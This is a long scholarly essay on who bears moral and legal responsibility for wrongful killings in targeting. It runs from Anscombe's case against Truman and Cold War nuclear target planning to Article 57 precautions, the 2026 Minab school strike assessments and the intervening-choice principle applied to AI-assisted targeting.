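When Oxford University gave Truman an honorary degree in 1956, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed it. In *Mr. Truman's Degree* (Anscombe, 1956), she argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. She counted as innocent anyone who is neither fighting nor supplying fighters with the means to fight. By her definition, a soldier asleep in camp is a legitimate target, but a farmer whose wheat may feed the troops is not. She wrote that Truman was a murderer because he ordered the killing of innocent people at Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a means of forcing Japan to surrender.

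Anscombe mockingly recounted the speech in Truman's defence. In her account, the speaker pointed out that Truman had not made the bombs by himself or decided without consulting anybody, and argued that you can't hold a man responsible just because "his is the signature at the foot of the ...". Anscombe thought this defence would have been poorly received at Nuremberg. For her, the help and advice of others did not make the decision any less Truman's. Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, likewise describes her as charging Truman with authorising mass murder.

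Others could also be guilty. Anscombe believed that people could share in the guilt of a bad action merely by praising it, which was why she objected to the degree. On that view, a committee that ranks cities by how badly a blast would damage them can hardly escape blame just because the president gives the final approval.

The usual defence of the atomic bombings is that they saved lives by making an invasion of Japan unnecessary. Anscombe accepted that they probably did, given the conditions. But she thought the Allies had helped create those conditions by insisting on unconditional surrender and disregarding Japan's attempts to negotiate. The same objection applies to commanders who demand more strikes than their staff can check and then blame a lack of time.

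Truman's diary is a problem for her argument. On 25 July 1945 he wrote that he had told Stimson to use the bomb on military objectives and not on women and children. If he believed that, he did not intend to kill civilians, and his advisers had left him with a badly mistaken idea of the target. He would then resemble the prosecutor in Davidovic's story who charges an innocent man because of a misleading file. But as president, Truman could have asked how many people lived in Hiroshima. He also knew what had happened there by the time the second bomb fell three days later.

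Anscombe accepted that an army bombing munitions factories and dockyards as carefully as it can will certainly kill some innocent people, and she did not call this murder. She added that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder". This second test fits AI-assisted targeting better than her charge against Truman does. An officer who bombs a man wrongly flagged as a fighter is not choosing to kill an innocent person as a means to an end. But someone who lowers the threshold for flagging people without asking how many of the new names are wrong may well be unscrupulous in this sense.

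She did not say how much care is enough. She answered people who ask where to draw the line by saying that some acts are clearly on one side of it, even if nobody can place it exactly. That answer is enough to judge Hiroshima, if she is right about the facts, but not to decide whether an officer needs three minutes or an hour to check a file.

### The Bombing Encyclopedia

After the war, the US Air Force began to prepare target lists before it had an enemy to attack. James Lowe, who directed the research, described the method in lectures that Limn's *The Bombing Encyclopedia of the World* quotes. Analysts plotted possible targets on maps, numbered them and punched the facts about each onto a card. A machine could then pick out, for instance, every fighter-aircraft plant near Moscow. Lowe wanted to pass a country's 70,000 possible targets through a "fine mesh" until 70 or even seven were left,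 and he promised that such lists could be obtained "without error". The machine might sort the cards perfectly, but it could not check whether the facts on them were still true. The target numbers that the American military uses today descend from this system.

Clinard's *Developments in Air Targeting*, a secret 1959 article that the CIA has since released, says the list grew from about 2,000 entries in 1946 to more than 78,000. Clinard explained that more destructive weapons had "made it necessary" to include areas and installations that analysts had previously left out. Such weapons made it possible to attack more places, and the analysts then found places to attack, but it is hard to see why the weapons made this necessary. A separate inventory, the basis for war plans, had over 14,000 entries, including 4,500 populated places.

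The historian David Rosenberg found that intelligence estimates also encouraged the air force to demand more weapons for a growing list of targets, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, listed 1,100 airfields and 1,200 population centres in a study of the atomic weapons it would need for 1959, according to Motherboard's *The US Declassifies Its 1959 List of Cold War Nuke Targets*. In Gaza, too, software that produced more targets made a faster bombing campaign possible, which in turn created demand for more targets.

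The people who built these systems shared some of the worries that critics of AI have now. Clinard warned analysts who filled in the forms against taking "a mechanical approach to the information", because they might lose their feel for the intelligence. Johnson, in *Developments in Air Targeting*, the last article in the same series, looked forward to a giant computer for air intelligence but insisted that the human analyst was still "the keystone of the effort". The air force already had a program that could estimate deaths in 40,000 separate areas, so nobody had to rely on a general guess about an attack's effects.

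One of those analysts, Henry Nash, later became a political science professor and wondered how he and his colleagues could have calmly planned to burn vast numbers of strangers. Geographical Imaginations' *Bombing Encyclopedia of the World* (2012) quotes his account of what he called the "bureaucratization of homicide". Analysts nominated a target by writing about 50 words on what it was and why it mattered. Each person did one small part of the work, committees approved of one another's efforts, and a special security clearance felt like a reward. The technical problems were absorbing, and the effect of the weapons on human life became "an incidental consideration".

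Nash's explanation fits planners who mean no harm to anyone in particular. Anscombe would probably have thought it too forgiving. She wrote that people have such weapons because they are murderous, not the other way around. Clinard's numbers are some evidence that the weapons had an effect of their own.

### The plan for nuclear war

In 1960 the United States combined its nuclear forces in one plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for the 1962 fiscal year, or SIOP-62. In a first strike with its full force, the United States would send more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. In retaliation with only the forces on high alert, it would send 1,706 weapons against 725 targets. The target list included at least 130 cities.

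The number of weapons depended partly on how certain the planners wanted to be. Suppose each weapon has a 75 percent chance of arriving and destroys its target if it does. The chance that at least one of n weapons arrives is

1 − 0.25ⁿ

which is 75 percent with one weapon, 94 percent with two and 98 percent with three. If the planners want to be 90 percent sure, two weapons are enough. If they want 97 percent, they need three. Notes in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cite Rosenberg's evidence that the planning staff sought assurances as high as 97 percent for the first 200 aiming points. In this simple model, going from 90 to 97 percent adds 200 nuclear weapons. The real calculations were more complicated, but the full plan did use about three weapons per target.

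The staff also set such high standards for damage that a city like Nagasaki would require three 80-kiloton weapons, although a single 22-kiloton bomb had devastated Nagasaki itself. Army and navy leaders and White House scientists objected that weapons that missed their targets would still kill many people, and that fallout could endanger the United States.

The journalist Fred Kaplan, who saw navy files before the government closed them again, reported that the alert force would have killed 175 million people and the full force 285 million. These figures were probably too low, because the planners concentrated on blast and largely left out fire.

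John Rubel, a senior Pentagon official, attended a briefing on the plan in December 1960. In his memoir *Doomsday Delayed* (2008), he compared the briefing to the Wannsee Conference of 1942, at which Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. Someone asked what would happen if China was not in the war. Rubel recalled that General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, said he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would spoil the plan. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan treated all the communist countries alike, even any that stayed out of the war. By Rubel's account, no one else there spoke against it.

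In *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg recalled that as a young consultant in 1961 he drafted a request, sent in President Kennedy's name, for the number of people the plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. The Joint Chiefs replied with a graph showing 275 million deaths at first, rising to 325 million within six months. Rubel and Ellsberg both wrote decades later, after they had come to regard the plan as monstrous, so their memories of the mood are less reliable than the weapon counts. But Ellsberg's account shows that the planners could say, when asked, how many people they expected to kill.

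The presidents' reactions are the best evidence here about final approval. President Eisenhower said the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but his administration approved it. Kennedy reportedly said "And we call ourselves the human race" after a briefing on nuclear war, possibly in 1961. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, was also appalled, yet the first plan revised under him was still massively destructive, according to the National Security Archive (2007).

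These men had all the authority they needed and months to think, but the plan came as a single package. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had wanted nuclear operations planned in advance "for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible". In a crisis the president could have used the plan or rejected it, but could hardly have gone through 1,060 targets and removed the Chinese ones. A commander who receives a wave of strikes already matched to aircraft and timed to the minute has a similar problem, though on a far smaller scale and with a better chance of rejecting individual strikes.

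Nobody had to answer for the plan because it was never carried out. Only historians and a few of the planners themselves judged the people who made it.

### Eichmann and the "desk killer"

Eichmann ran the Berlin office that organised the deportations. German speakers call a person who commits such crimes through paperwork a *Schreibtischtäter*, or "desk perpetrator", and the usual English term is "desk killer". Many people associate the idea with the philosopher Hannah Arendt, whose *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) portrayed Eichmann as a man who did terrible things without really thinking about them.

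At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, Eichmann argued that he had been a "small cog" who arranged train timetables. The court rejected this and found, in a judgment available as *Eichmann Fall*, that his main work was finding Jews to fill the trains. He acted under general orders but had wide discretion. Officials in Paris or The Hague would send him a proposal, and two weeks later it might go back to them as an order from Berlin. He also opposed letting thousands of Jews leave Hungary even though Hitler had agreed to it. That is hard to reconcile with Arendt's portrait of him, and later historians have found more evidence that he believed in what he was doing.

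The court then said that a participant's closeness to the actual killer "means nothing" for the measure of his responsibility. In general, it said, "the degree of responsibility increases as we draw further away" from the person who uses the weapon. At sentencing it made a similar point, quoted in Time's *Israel Judgment Day*, that someone who delivers a victim to his death may be even more responsible than the person who kills him. Israel's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Eichmann Appeals Judgement* (1962).

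In the sentence about distance, which is often quoted without its ending, the court said that responsibility grows as we "reach the higher ranks of command". The judges were talking about people who were far from the killing because they were in charge of it. Distance alone did not make a railway worker in Hungary, hundreds of miles from the gas chambers, more responsible than the guards. The sentence also comes from a second line of argument, in which the court, having already found Eichmann guilty of the whole crime, considered what would follow if he answered only for the parts in which he had taken part himself.

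### Why target planners are not Eichmann

The first problem with comparing target planners to Eichmann is that their purposes differ. Eichmann was administering a genocide whose goal was the death of its victims, and Germany's Jews had no way to end it by surrendering. Target planners may be fighting a just war by lawful means, and they stop if the enemy surrenders. Even the area bombing of German cities, which did target civilians, ended when Germany surrendered.

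Accurate records also have different effects in the two cases. More people would have died if Eichmann's clerks had kept better records, and no correction could have made a deportation list lawful. A targeting staff is supposed to separate those it may attack from those it may not, so better records should reduce the number of people killed by mistake, and a correction such as removing a school can make a target list more lawful.

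The court was also dividing responsibility for something it had already found to be a crime. If a strike on a missile depot is lawful and the planners took proper care, there is no guilt to assign, however many ranks separate them from the crew. Rubel's comparison with Wannsee is closer than most, because the planners he watched expected to kill hundreds of millions of people, many of them in countries that might not have been in the war. But unlike anyone at Wannsee, they hoped to avoid carrying out their plan, since having it might prevent the war.

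The older bombing plans also differ from AI-assisted targeting in that they did not try to identify individuals. Lindemann's arithmetic could not produce a false positive, because everyone in the 58 towns was part of the target. The Target Committee did not need to know who lived in Hiroshima. An army that uses software to pick out individual fighters at least claims to tell them apart from their neighbours, which is a real improvement on 1942 if the claim is true. It can also mistake a civilian for a fighter, which the planners of 1942 could not do, and people can be held to account for how often that happens.

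The Jerusalem court's way of testing Eichmann's excuse does carry over. The court looked past his title to what he had the power to change. Friends of Meyers, a Dutch law professor held in a transit camp with his family, tried to save the family from deportation to the East. Eichmann's office could not let them emigrate, because Himmler had kept that power for himself. But Eichmann's deputy agreed on the spot to hold back their deportation, which the German officials in the Netherlands could not decide for themselves. The Nazis later sent the family to the Terezin ghetto, and they survived.

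An intelligence officer who can take a man's name off a target list has power over who dies, however far away the bomb falls. So does a general who can lower the number of bystanders a strike may kill. A junior analyst in the next office who can only type in the coordinates has much less.

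## What does the law of war require of those who plan an attack?

Target planners, unlike Eichmann, can do their work lawfully if they choose military targets and take proper care to protect civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out what that care involves, in rules that lawyers call precautions in attack.

### Article 57, clause by clause

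| Clause | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians in military operations | Not specified |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm | The same people |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm | The same people |
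| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if the target proves not to be military or the expected harm excessive | Not specified |
| 57(2)(c) | Warn civilians in advance, unless circumstances do not permit | Not specified |
| 57(3) | Among targets of similar military value, choose the one that endangers civilians least | Not specified |

The duty of constant care is the broadest because it applies to all military operations, not only to attacks, which the treaty defines as acts of violence against the enemy. A 1987 commentary published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which oversees the Geneva Conventions, interprets "military operations" to include any activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. Updating a target database before a war would fit that description. But the duty is vague, so it is hard to show that someone has broken it.

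The ICRC's draft offered the negotiators two versions of the duty to verify. Planners would have to "ensure" that a target was military, or only take "all reasonable steps" to ensure it. The states settled on "everything feasible", which some of them understood to mean whatever was practicable in the circumstances, including those relevant to the operation's success. The commentators thought the reference to the operation's success was too broad, because an army could use it to neglect its duties. They accepted that people who plan distant attacks must rely on information from others, but wrote that planners must ask for more information in case of doubt, "even if there is only slight doubt". The commentary is influential but does not bind states.

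Whether a check is feasible often depends on the pace of the campaign. Article 57 does not expressly address a commander who demands 1,000 strikes in a day and then says there was too little time for checks. Accepting that excuse would let any army reduce its duties by attacking faster.

"Means and methods" covers the choice of weapon, the aimpoint and the time of the attack. The ICRC's commentators wrote that if one well-placed 500-kilogram bomb is enough, there is no reason to drop ten tons. An army may take its stocks into account, so saving guided bombs for later isn't automatically unlawful. Planners who save them must still minimise the harm from the bombs they use, for instance by striking when people who live nearby are away.

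The rule on similar targets affects how planners can use software that ranks targets. Suppose a program values two depots at 8 points each, and striking the first would endanger six civilians while striking the second would endanger none. If the program's formula leaves out civilians, the depots tie, but Article 57 requires the planner to choose the second. The rule doesn't apply if one target scores 10 points and the other 5, because their military value is not similar.

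### How far down and how early do the duties reach?

At the drafting conference, Switzerland worried that the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" would burden junior soldiers with a responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Austria agreed, saying that junior personnel could not be expected to take all these precautions, especially to judge proportionality during an attack. When Switzerland ratified the treaty in 1982, it declared that the duties applied only to commanders of battalions and larger units, but it withdrew that declaration in 2005. The ICRC's commentators had some sympathy with the concern but concluded that a very large majority of delegations wanted a single rule for all situations, including close combat in which a junior officer has to decide.

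That argument was about junior officers near the fighting, not planners far behind it. The word "plan" would add little if the duties fell only on the person who gives final approval.

Britain's 2004 military manual assigns the duties to anyone with some choice about how to carry out an attack, from a commander-in-chief and the planning staff to a lone soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Its test, like the Jerusalem court's, is what a person could change. People who only carry out orders must still stop an attack if it turns out to be unlawful, but Britain declared when it ratified the treaty that this duty extends only to those with the authority and practical ability to do so. A crew given only a set of coordinates will rarely have reason to stop an attack.

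Britain also declared that planners have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This protects them from being judged in hindsight, but it gives little protection to someone who leaves available information unread. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal. It wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. On that view, the duties begin well before anyone chooses a target. If an army's analyst has recorded a change at a target in one computer system, the army can't easily argue that the information was unavailable because its planners used a different system.

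### What binds states outside the treaty?

None of the three main parties to the 2026 war had joined Additional Protocol I. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. Customary law still binds them. It consists of the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. The ICRC concluded in a 2005 study that the main duties in Article 57 are customary law. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, but its army's lawyers argued in 1991 that the rule on choosing among similar targets was not customary law.

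The ICRC study places the duty to verify on "each party to the conflict", while the treaty places it on those who plan or decide on an attack. The study's wording makes it easier to hold a state responsible, because it doesn't matter whether the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command should have corrected a record, but it is less useful for working out which person failed.

Article 36 of the treaty also requires a state to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful before using it. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, argue that systems such as Lavender need this review, but acknowledge that Article 36 does not bind Israel and that no customary rule requires a review. Even for states that have joined the treaty, it is debatable whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare.

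### Is setting a threshold or an allowance planning an attack?

Article 57 refers to "an attack" and "the objectives to be attacked". When an officer lowers a classifier's threshold from 80 to 70, the army may not be preparing an attack, and the officer can't name anyone it will strike as a result. On a literal reading of the article, that is a reason to say the officer isn't yet planning an attack.

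Scharf and Bazzy, by contrast, argue that using software to filter targets in advance moves discretion from commanders on the battlefield to the people who set the software's logic, thresholds and training data. In their view, those people then take part in targeting, however far they are from the fighting.

The answer probably depends on whether the analysts' later checks satisfy the duty to verify. If they check only that the target is a man, as Abraham's sources alleged, verification depends mostly on the threshold, and setting it is very hard to distinguish from planning. Even if a court disagreed, the duty of constant care would still apply.

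Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, makes a similar argument about old data in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She writes that military planners can choose which datasets a targeting platform uses and have it flag old ones. If someone fed the platform outdated data, she argues, failing to configure it properly would itself violate the duty to take feasible precautions. She was discussing what would follow if AI had played a part in the Minab strike, though she thought AI was unlikely to have been the main cause.

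A civilian casualty allowance is easier to classify, because it is an instruction about attacks. Its proportionality is harder to judge, because the treaty refers to the "concrete and direct military advantage" of an attack, not of a class of attacks. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer quoted by Scharf and Bazzy, said that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on some occasions and definitely not on others. In her view, "You can't just set a tolerable number for a category of targets" and assume that each strike will be lawful.

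An allowance can be lawful if it is used only to send difficult cases to a higher officer, because someone still weighs harm against advantage in every case. If officers treat the number as permission to skip that comparison, the general who set it and the officer who approved the strike could both have failed in the same duty.

### The legal assessments of Minab

Human Rights Watch published the first detailed assessment, *Iran* (2026), 12 days after the strike, when reporters had just learned of the military's preliminary findings. It concluded that the United States had violated the customary duty to verify. Sarah Yager, the group's Washington director, said the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The group did not call it a war crime, because that would require proof that someone had acted deliberately or recklessly. It wanted investigators to find out what those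 responsible knew, or should have known, about the school.

On 24 March, Bo agreed that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but she went further, arguing that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires. She argued that the school looked so clearly like a school that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff had at least consciously accepted the risk of hitting civilians.

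That inference is a big step, because the walls and play areas were visible to a careful person but don't prove that anyone saw them. A planner who never opened the new images may have been grossly negligent without accepting any risk. The warnings that CNN reported four months later are better evidence of recklessness, but only against the commanders who received them.

The most serious conclusion came in September, when a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The finding covered Minab and a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, and the mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in the two. In law, indiscriminate attacks include those not directed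 at a specific military objective, so the term can apply even though the missiles hit the building at which officers had aimed them.

The mission thought the failure to update the intelligence went beyond negligence. It wrote that the United States had struck the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report. The article also says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without checking it well enough. That is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, in which the error came from an old database entry, because someone looking for a particular commander would presumably have had fresh intelligence.

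All three assessments point to a failure to verify the target, and so does Amnesty International UK's *USA/Iran*. *USA/Iran* refers to both those who planned the strike and those who carried it out. This part of the case is strong because the school's new walls had been visible from above for about ten years. The Pentagon could weaken the case by showing that it checked the site and had good reason to think it was military, but it has not published its findings.

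### Why it is harder to convict a person

A state can break the law through the combined failures of many people, but a criminal court must decide what each defendant did and knew. It can't combine several officers' knowledge to find that one of them had a guilty mind. The United States as a whole may have been aware of a substantial risk because one person had seen the wall and others had seen a warning about old records, but a prosecutor would have to identify somebody who was aware of the risk and went ahead.

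Courts also disagree about what state of mind a conviction requires. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. But *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites a 2008 decision of the International Criminal Court (ICC) as requiring direct intent for such crimes. A planner who took a reckless risk with old data might therefore be guilty under the first standard but not the second. The ICC may never decide such a case, since the United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it. Palestine has, however, which gives the court jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza.

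A mistake of fact can rule out intent. Bo discusses a soldier who attacks a vehicle he genuinely believes is an enemy tank. An officer who bombs a man because software wrongly flagged him may be in the same position. Scharf and Bazzy say that the officer meant to strike the target, so the issue is whether relying on the software was reasonable.

Large numbers make this defence harder to assess. Suppose an officer approves 100 strikes from a list on which 10 percent of the names are wrong. The officer can honestly believe that each target is probably a fighter. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 names are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so the officer can be practically certain of attacking some civilians. Under the ICC's statute, people generally intend a consequence if they know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". It is unclear whether certainty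 about the whole batch would be enough to convict, since the prosecutor must also prove that the officer directed a particular attack at civilians.

The main legal precedent for a wrong entry in a target file, NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, gives prosecutors little encouragement. The committee that reviewed the NATO campaign advised against holding the aircrew responsible, because others had given them the wrong target, and against holding senior leaders responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. It did not recommend investigating the people at that agency either. Bo quotes two American writers, Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, on how everyone involved can avoid blame. The person who estimates casualties blames pressure from the commander, the commander trusts the estimate, and everyone can attribute the mistake to bad intelligence.

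Bo doesn't think the gap is inevitable. She expects courts to pay more attention to whether people could foresee the risk, and to failures to supervise a system. She also warns against blaming whoever is nearest. After some aviation accidents, people blamed the pilots even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. The officer who approves a strike could be blamed in the same way. As of 2025, Bo wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

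Scharf and Bazzy propose adapting two doctrines. Under one of them, command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent subordinates' crimes that he or she should have known about. They suggest treating AI systems as "digital subordinates", with several kinds of people, including developers, as their commanders. A prosecutor wouldn't have to prove intent, because "should have known" is a negligence standard. But the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that software can't have a guilty mind, and the officer who believed its output may not have had one either. Alessandra Spadaro, another lawyer, titled her article on the subject "A Weapon is No Subordinate".

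Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal relies on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He supplied weapons and helped organise the attack but did not carry out the killings. They argue that someone who knowingly relies on a risky targeting system could likewise be an accessory. The comparison works for a planner who knows that colleagues intend to attack civilians, but it is much weaker for one who knows only that they will make mistakes, because Katanga was convicted of helping a group whose criminal purpose he knew about.

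### What the weapons talks leave out

Governments have spent more than ten years discussing new rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 the convention's review conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so opposition from powers including the United States and Russia was enough to block negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

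The members instead told a group of experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker during the last night. By half past three in the morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result non-committal, while the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called it a "significant step forward".

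Even a strong treaty like this might have had little effect on planners' choices. The talks cover only autonomous weapons, so they leave out Lavender, Gospel and Maven as long as a person approves the target, even if the approval takes 20 seconds. Bo points out that an army could switch some decision-support systems to an autonomous mode. A ban limited to autonomous weapons could also encourage an army to keep a person just to approve whatever the software recommends.

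One reason for the narrow scope is that a person who decides on an attack already has duties under Article 57 or customary law. Another is that decision support would be difficult to define without including ordinary databases and spreadsheets, and negotiators who can't agree on weapons are unlikely to agree on intelligence software. But states could regulate what planners do without defining the software. For example, they could require armies to recheck old target records before a strike, measure error rates again whenever someone changes a threshold, and record who changed it. That record would also help a prosecutor identify whom to investigate first.

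## Does a final human approval take the blame off those who acted earlier?

A planner may be to blame for a wrongful death even if no court could convict them. Suppose software marks a baker as a fighter, analysts put him on the target list, and an officer approves the strike that kills him. The analysts can point out that the officer saw the file after they did and could have refused. Many people feel that a later choice like the officer's takes the blame off those who acted earlier, at least if the person who made it was free and knew the facts. Philosophers and lawyers have turned this feeling into a rule, the intervening-choice principle.

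### Abrams and the terrorists

The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended one version of the principle in 1981. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of course notes, retells his example. Terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thought that Abrams should refuse, and that if the terrorists then blew up the city, Abrams would not be responsible for the deaths, because their action came between his refusal and the deaths. Gewirth didn't think it was enough to say that Abrams only let these people die, or that their deaths were a side effect of his refusal.

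In general terms, Gewirth held that A is not responsible for a harm if, after A has acted, another person, B, produces it while knowing the relevant circumstances and either intending the harm or being reckless about it. He reasoned that B's act is the more direct cause and, unlike A's, is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs.

Lawyers know the principle best from a book by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes their conditions. The later act must be "free, deliberate and informed", the later person must intend the harm or recklessly risk it, and the two people must not be "acting in concert". Gewirth's version lacks the last condition. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, used a similar formula to clear a man who had handed a drug user a syringe of heroin, because the user had chosen to inject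 it. Du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, finds it strange to treat an addict craving his next fix as a model of free choice.

Defenders of the principle usually argue that each person controls only their own acts. Du Bois-Pedain traces this to the idea that either B's will controls B's act or A's will does, so the act can't belong to both. The argument has some appeal because it treats B as an adult who makes his own decisions, not as a tool. It also stops others from making A guilty whenever they like. Without some such rule, the terrorists could make Abrams a mass murderer just by making a threat.

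### A person and an unreliable machine

Even supporters have found the principle hard to justify. Sanford Kadish, a scholar of criminal law who defended it, argued that we can influence someone's voluntary act but can't cause it, since the person could always have chosen otherwise. But he admitted it was "a bit mysterious" where the underlying view of blame came from. Bazargan-Forward borrows a phrase from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler and calls it "an intuition in search of a foundation".

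The legal philosopher Michael Moore rejects the idea that free choices have no causes. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, agrees with him and compares two murders. In one, someone asks a friend to kill an innocent enemy, calculating a 60 percent chance that the friend will do it. In the other, the same person builds a machine to kill the enemy, and it works 60 percent of the time. Both attempts succeed. Bazargan-Forward thinks the person is liable on exactly the same basis in both cases.

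An army could face a similar choice. It could let its software launch 250 strikes without asking anyone, or add an officer who approves 240 of them, as in the invented example above. If the officer's approval cleared the planners of blame, they would be responsible for all the wrongful deaths in the first case and none in the second, even though the second has only ten fewer strikes. The army could then clear its planners by adding someone to approve the strikes.

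Further notes from the Pomona College course include two objections. The principle isn't specific to rights, so it would also apply if the terrorists demanded something harmless, such as Abrams's hat. If he refused, he would bear no responsibility for what happened to the city, which seems far too generous. And if he gave in to the original threat, he would be wholly responsible for his mother's death, while the terrorists who forced the choice on him would bear none. An officer whose commander presses him to approve strikes faster could be in a similar position.

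The philosopher Joel Feinberg preferred to treat the question as a matter of degree. According to du Bois-Pedain, he thought that the more predictable a person's behaviour is, the less it separates those who acted earlier from the result. Du Bois-Pedain applies this to an English case in which a woman poured acid over her former partner. Many months later, in constant pain, he asked Belgian doctors to end his life, and they did. His request was deliberate and informed, but du Bois-Pedain argues that the decision belonged to his attacker at least as much as to him, because only an extreme injury could have driven him to it. The Court of Appeal said the murder charge should go to the jury, which convicted the woman only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

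Feinberg's view is harder to apply to an officer who approves almost everything. The approvals are predictable, but they take so little to obtain that they may result more from the officer's carelessness than from anything in the files. Du Bois-Pedain adds that someone who knowingly exploits another person's weakness remains responsible. A planner who sends doubtful files to an officer because the officer signs whatever arrives can't escape blame by pointing to that carelessness.

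### Does the principle cover an officer's approval?

Moore's *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists what British and American courts generally require before a later person's act breaks the chain of causation. The table combines the main requirements with Hart and Honoré's conditions and applies them to the officer who approved the strike on the baker.

| The later person must | Does the officer? |
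|---|---|
| Act freely, without threats or a legal duty to comply | Partly: the officer may refuse, but may have orders to keep up the pace |
| Act deliberately | Doubtful, if each file gets 20 seconds |
| Know the relevant facts | No: the file calls the baker a fighter |
| Intend the harm or be reckless about it | Intends to kill the man, but is reckless about the mistake only if aware of the risk |
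| Have a motive that the earlier person did not supply | Mostly not: the campaign supplies it |
| Not act in concert with the earlier person | No: both are carrying out the same plan |

Gewirth's version, which has no condition about acting in concert, oddly implies that planners could be less to blame if they work with a careless officer than with a careful one. If a false file misleads a careful officer, that officer neither knows the relevant facts nor acts recklessly, so the planners remain responsible. But an officer who signs without reading is reckless and knows that nobody has checked, so the planners could argue that the officer's recklessness clears them.

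Hart and Honoré's account avoids this problem because the analysts and the officer don't act independently. Analysts write a file so that an officer can approve it, and the officer approves it to carry out the campaign. *Complicity* gives the comparable example of an armed robber and the man who lends him a gun for a quarter of the loot. The legal principle therefore wouldn't clear the planners even if the officer had plenty of time, knew everything and was entirely free to refuse.

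The officer who bombs the baker is doing what the plan requires with that file, so the mistake is part of the officer's joint work with the planner, even though the planner might object that they had agreed to attack only fighters. That objection is stronger when an officer departs from the plan. If an analyst marks a name "investigate only" and an officer who is short of targets bombs the man's house, the two were not acting together in that strike. The principle may then protect the analyst, but not if the analyst knew that officers regularly bombed people on that list.

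### Does the officer wrong the planner?

Bazargan-Forward (2016) reverses the usual question and asks whether acting last makes the later person's conduct worse. In the main example, a construction company employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The employee gives the vandal an opportunity but cannot make her take it, while the vandal can decide whether the employee's carelessness will contribute to any damage.

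The employee owes nobody anything if she walks away, but if she drives the bulldozer off, the owners of the damaged property may demand compensation from him. She therefore uses his act for a purpose he rejects and makes him answerable for the result. Bazargan-Forward concludes that she wrongs both the owners and the employee, while the employee commits only one wrong. If he had left the brake off and the wind had pushed the bulldozer into a wall, he would still have to pay, but nobody would have wronged him.

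The later person usually imposes a greater risk too. An analyst's work leads to a death only if an officer approves the strike and a crew carries it out, so the chance of a death is the product of those two chances. In the invented example, a person scheduled for a strike had a 94 percent chance of dying, and the officer's approval raised it to 98 percent. The gap is small because the officer refused so few strikes. Each person the software flagged had a less than 1 percent chance of dying, although the 25,000 flags together led to 235 deaths. Bazargan-Forward doesn't rest the argument on risk, partly because an earlier act can be riskier if several people might carry it through, as when one officer refuses a file but another may sign it.

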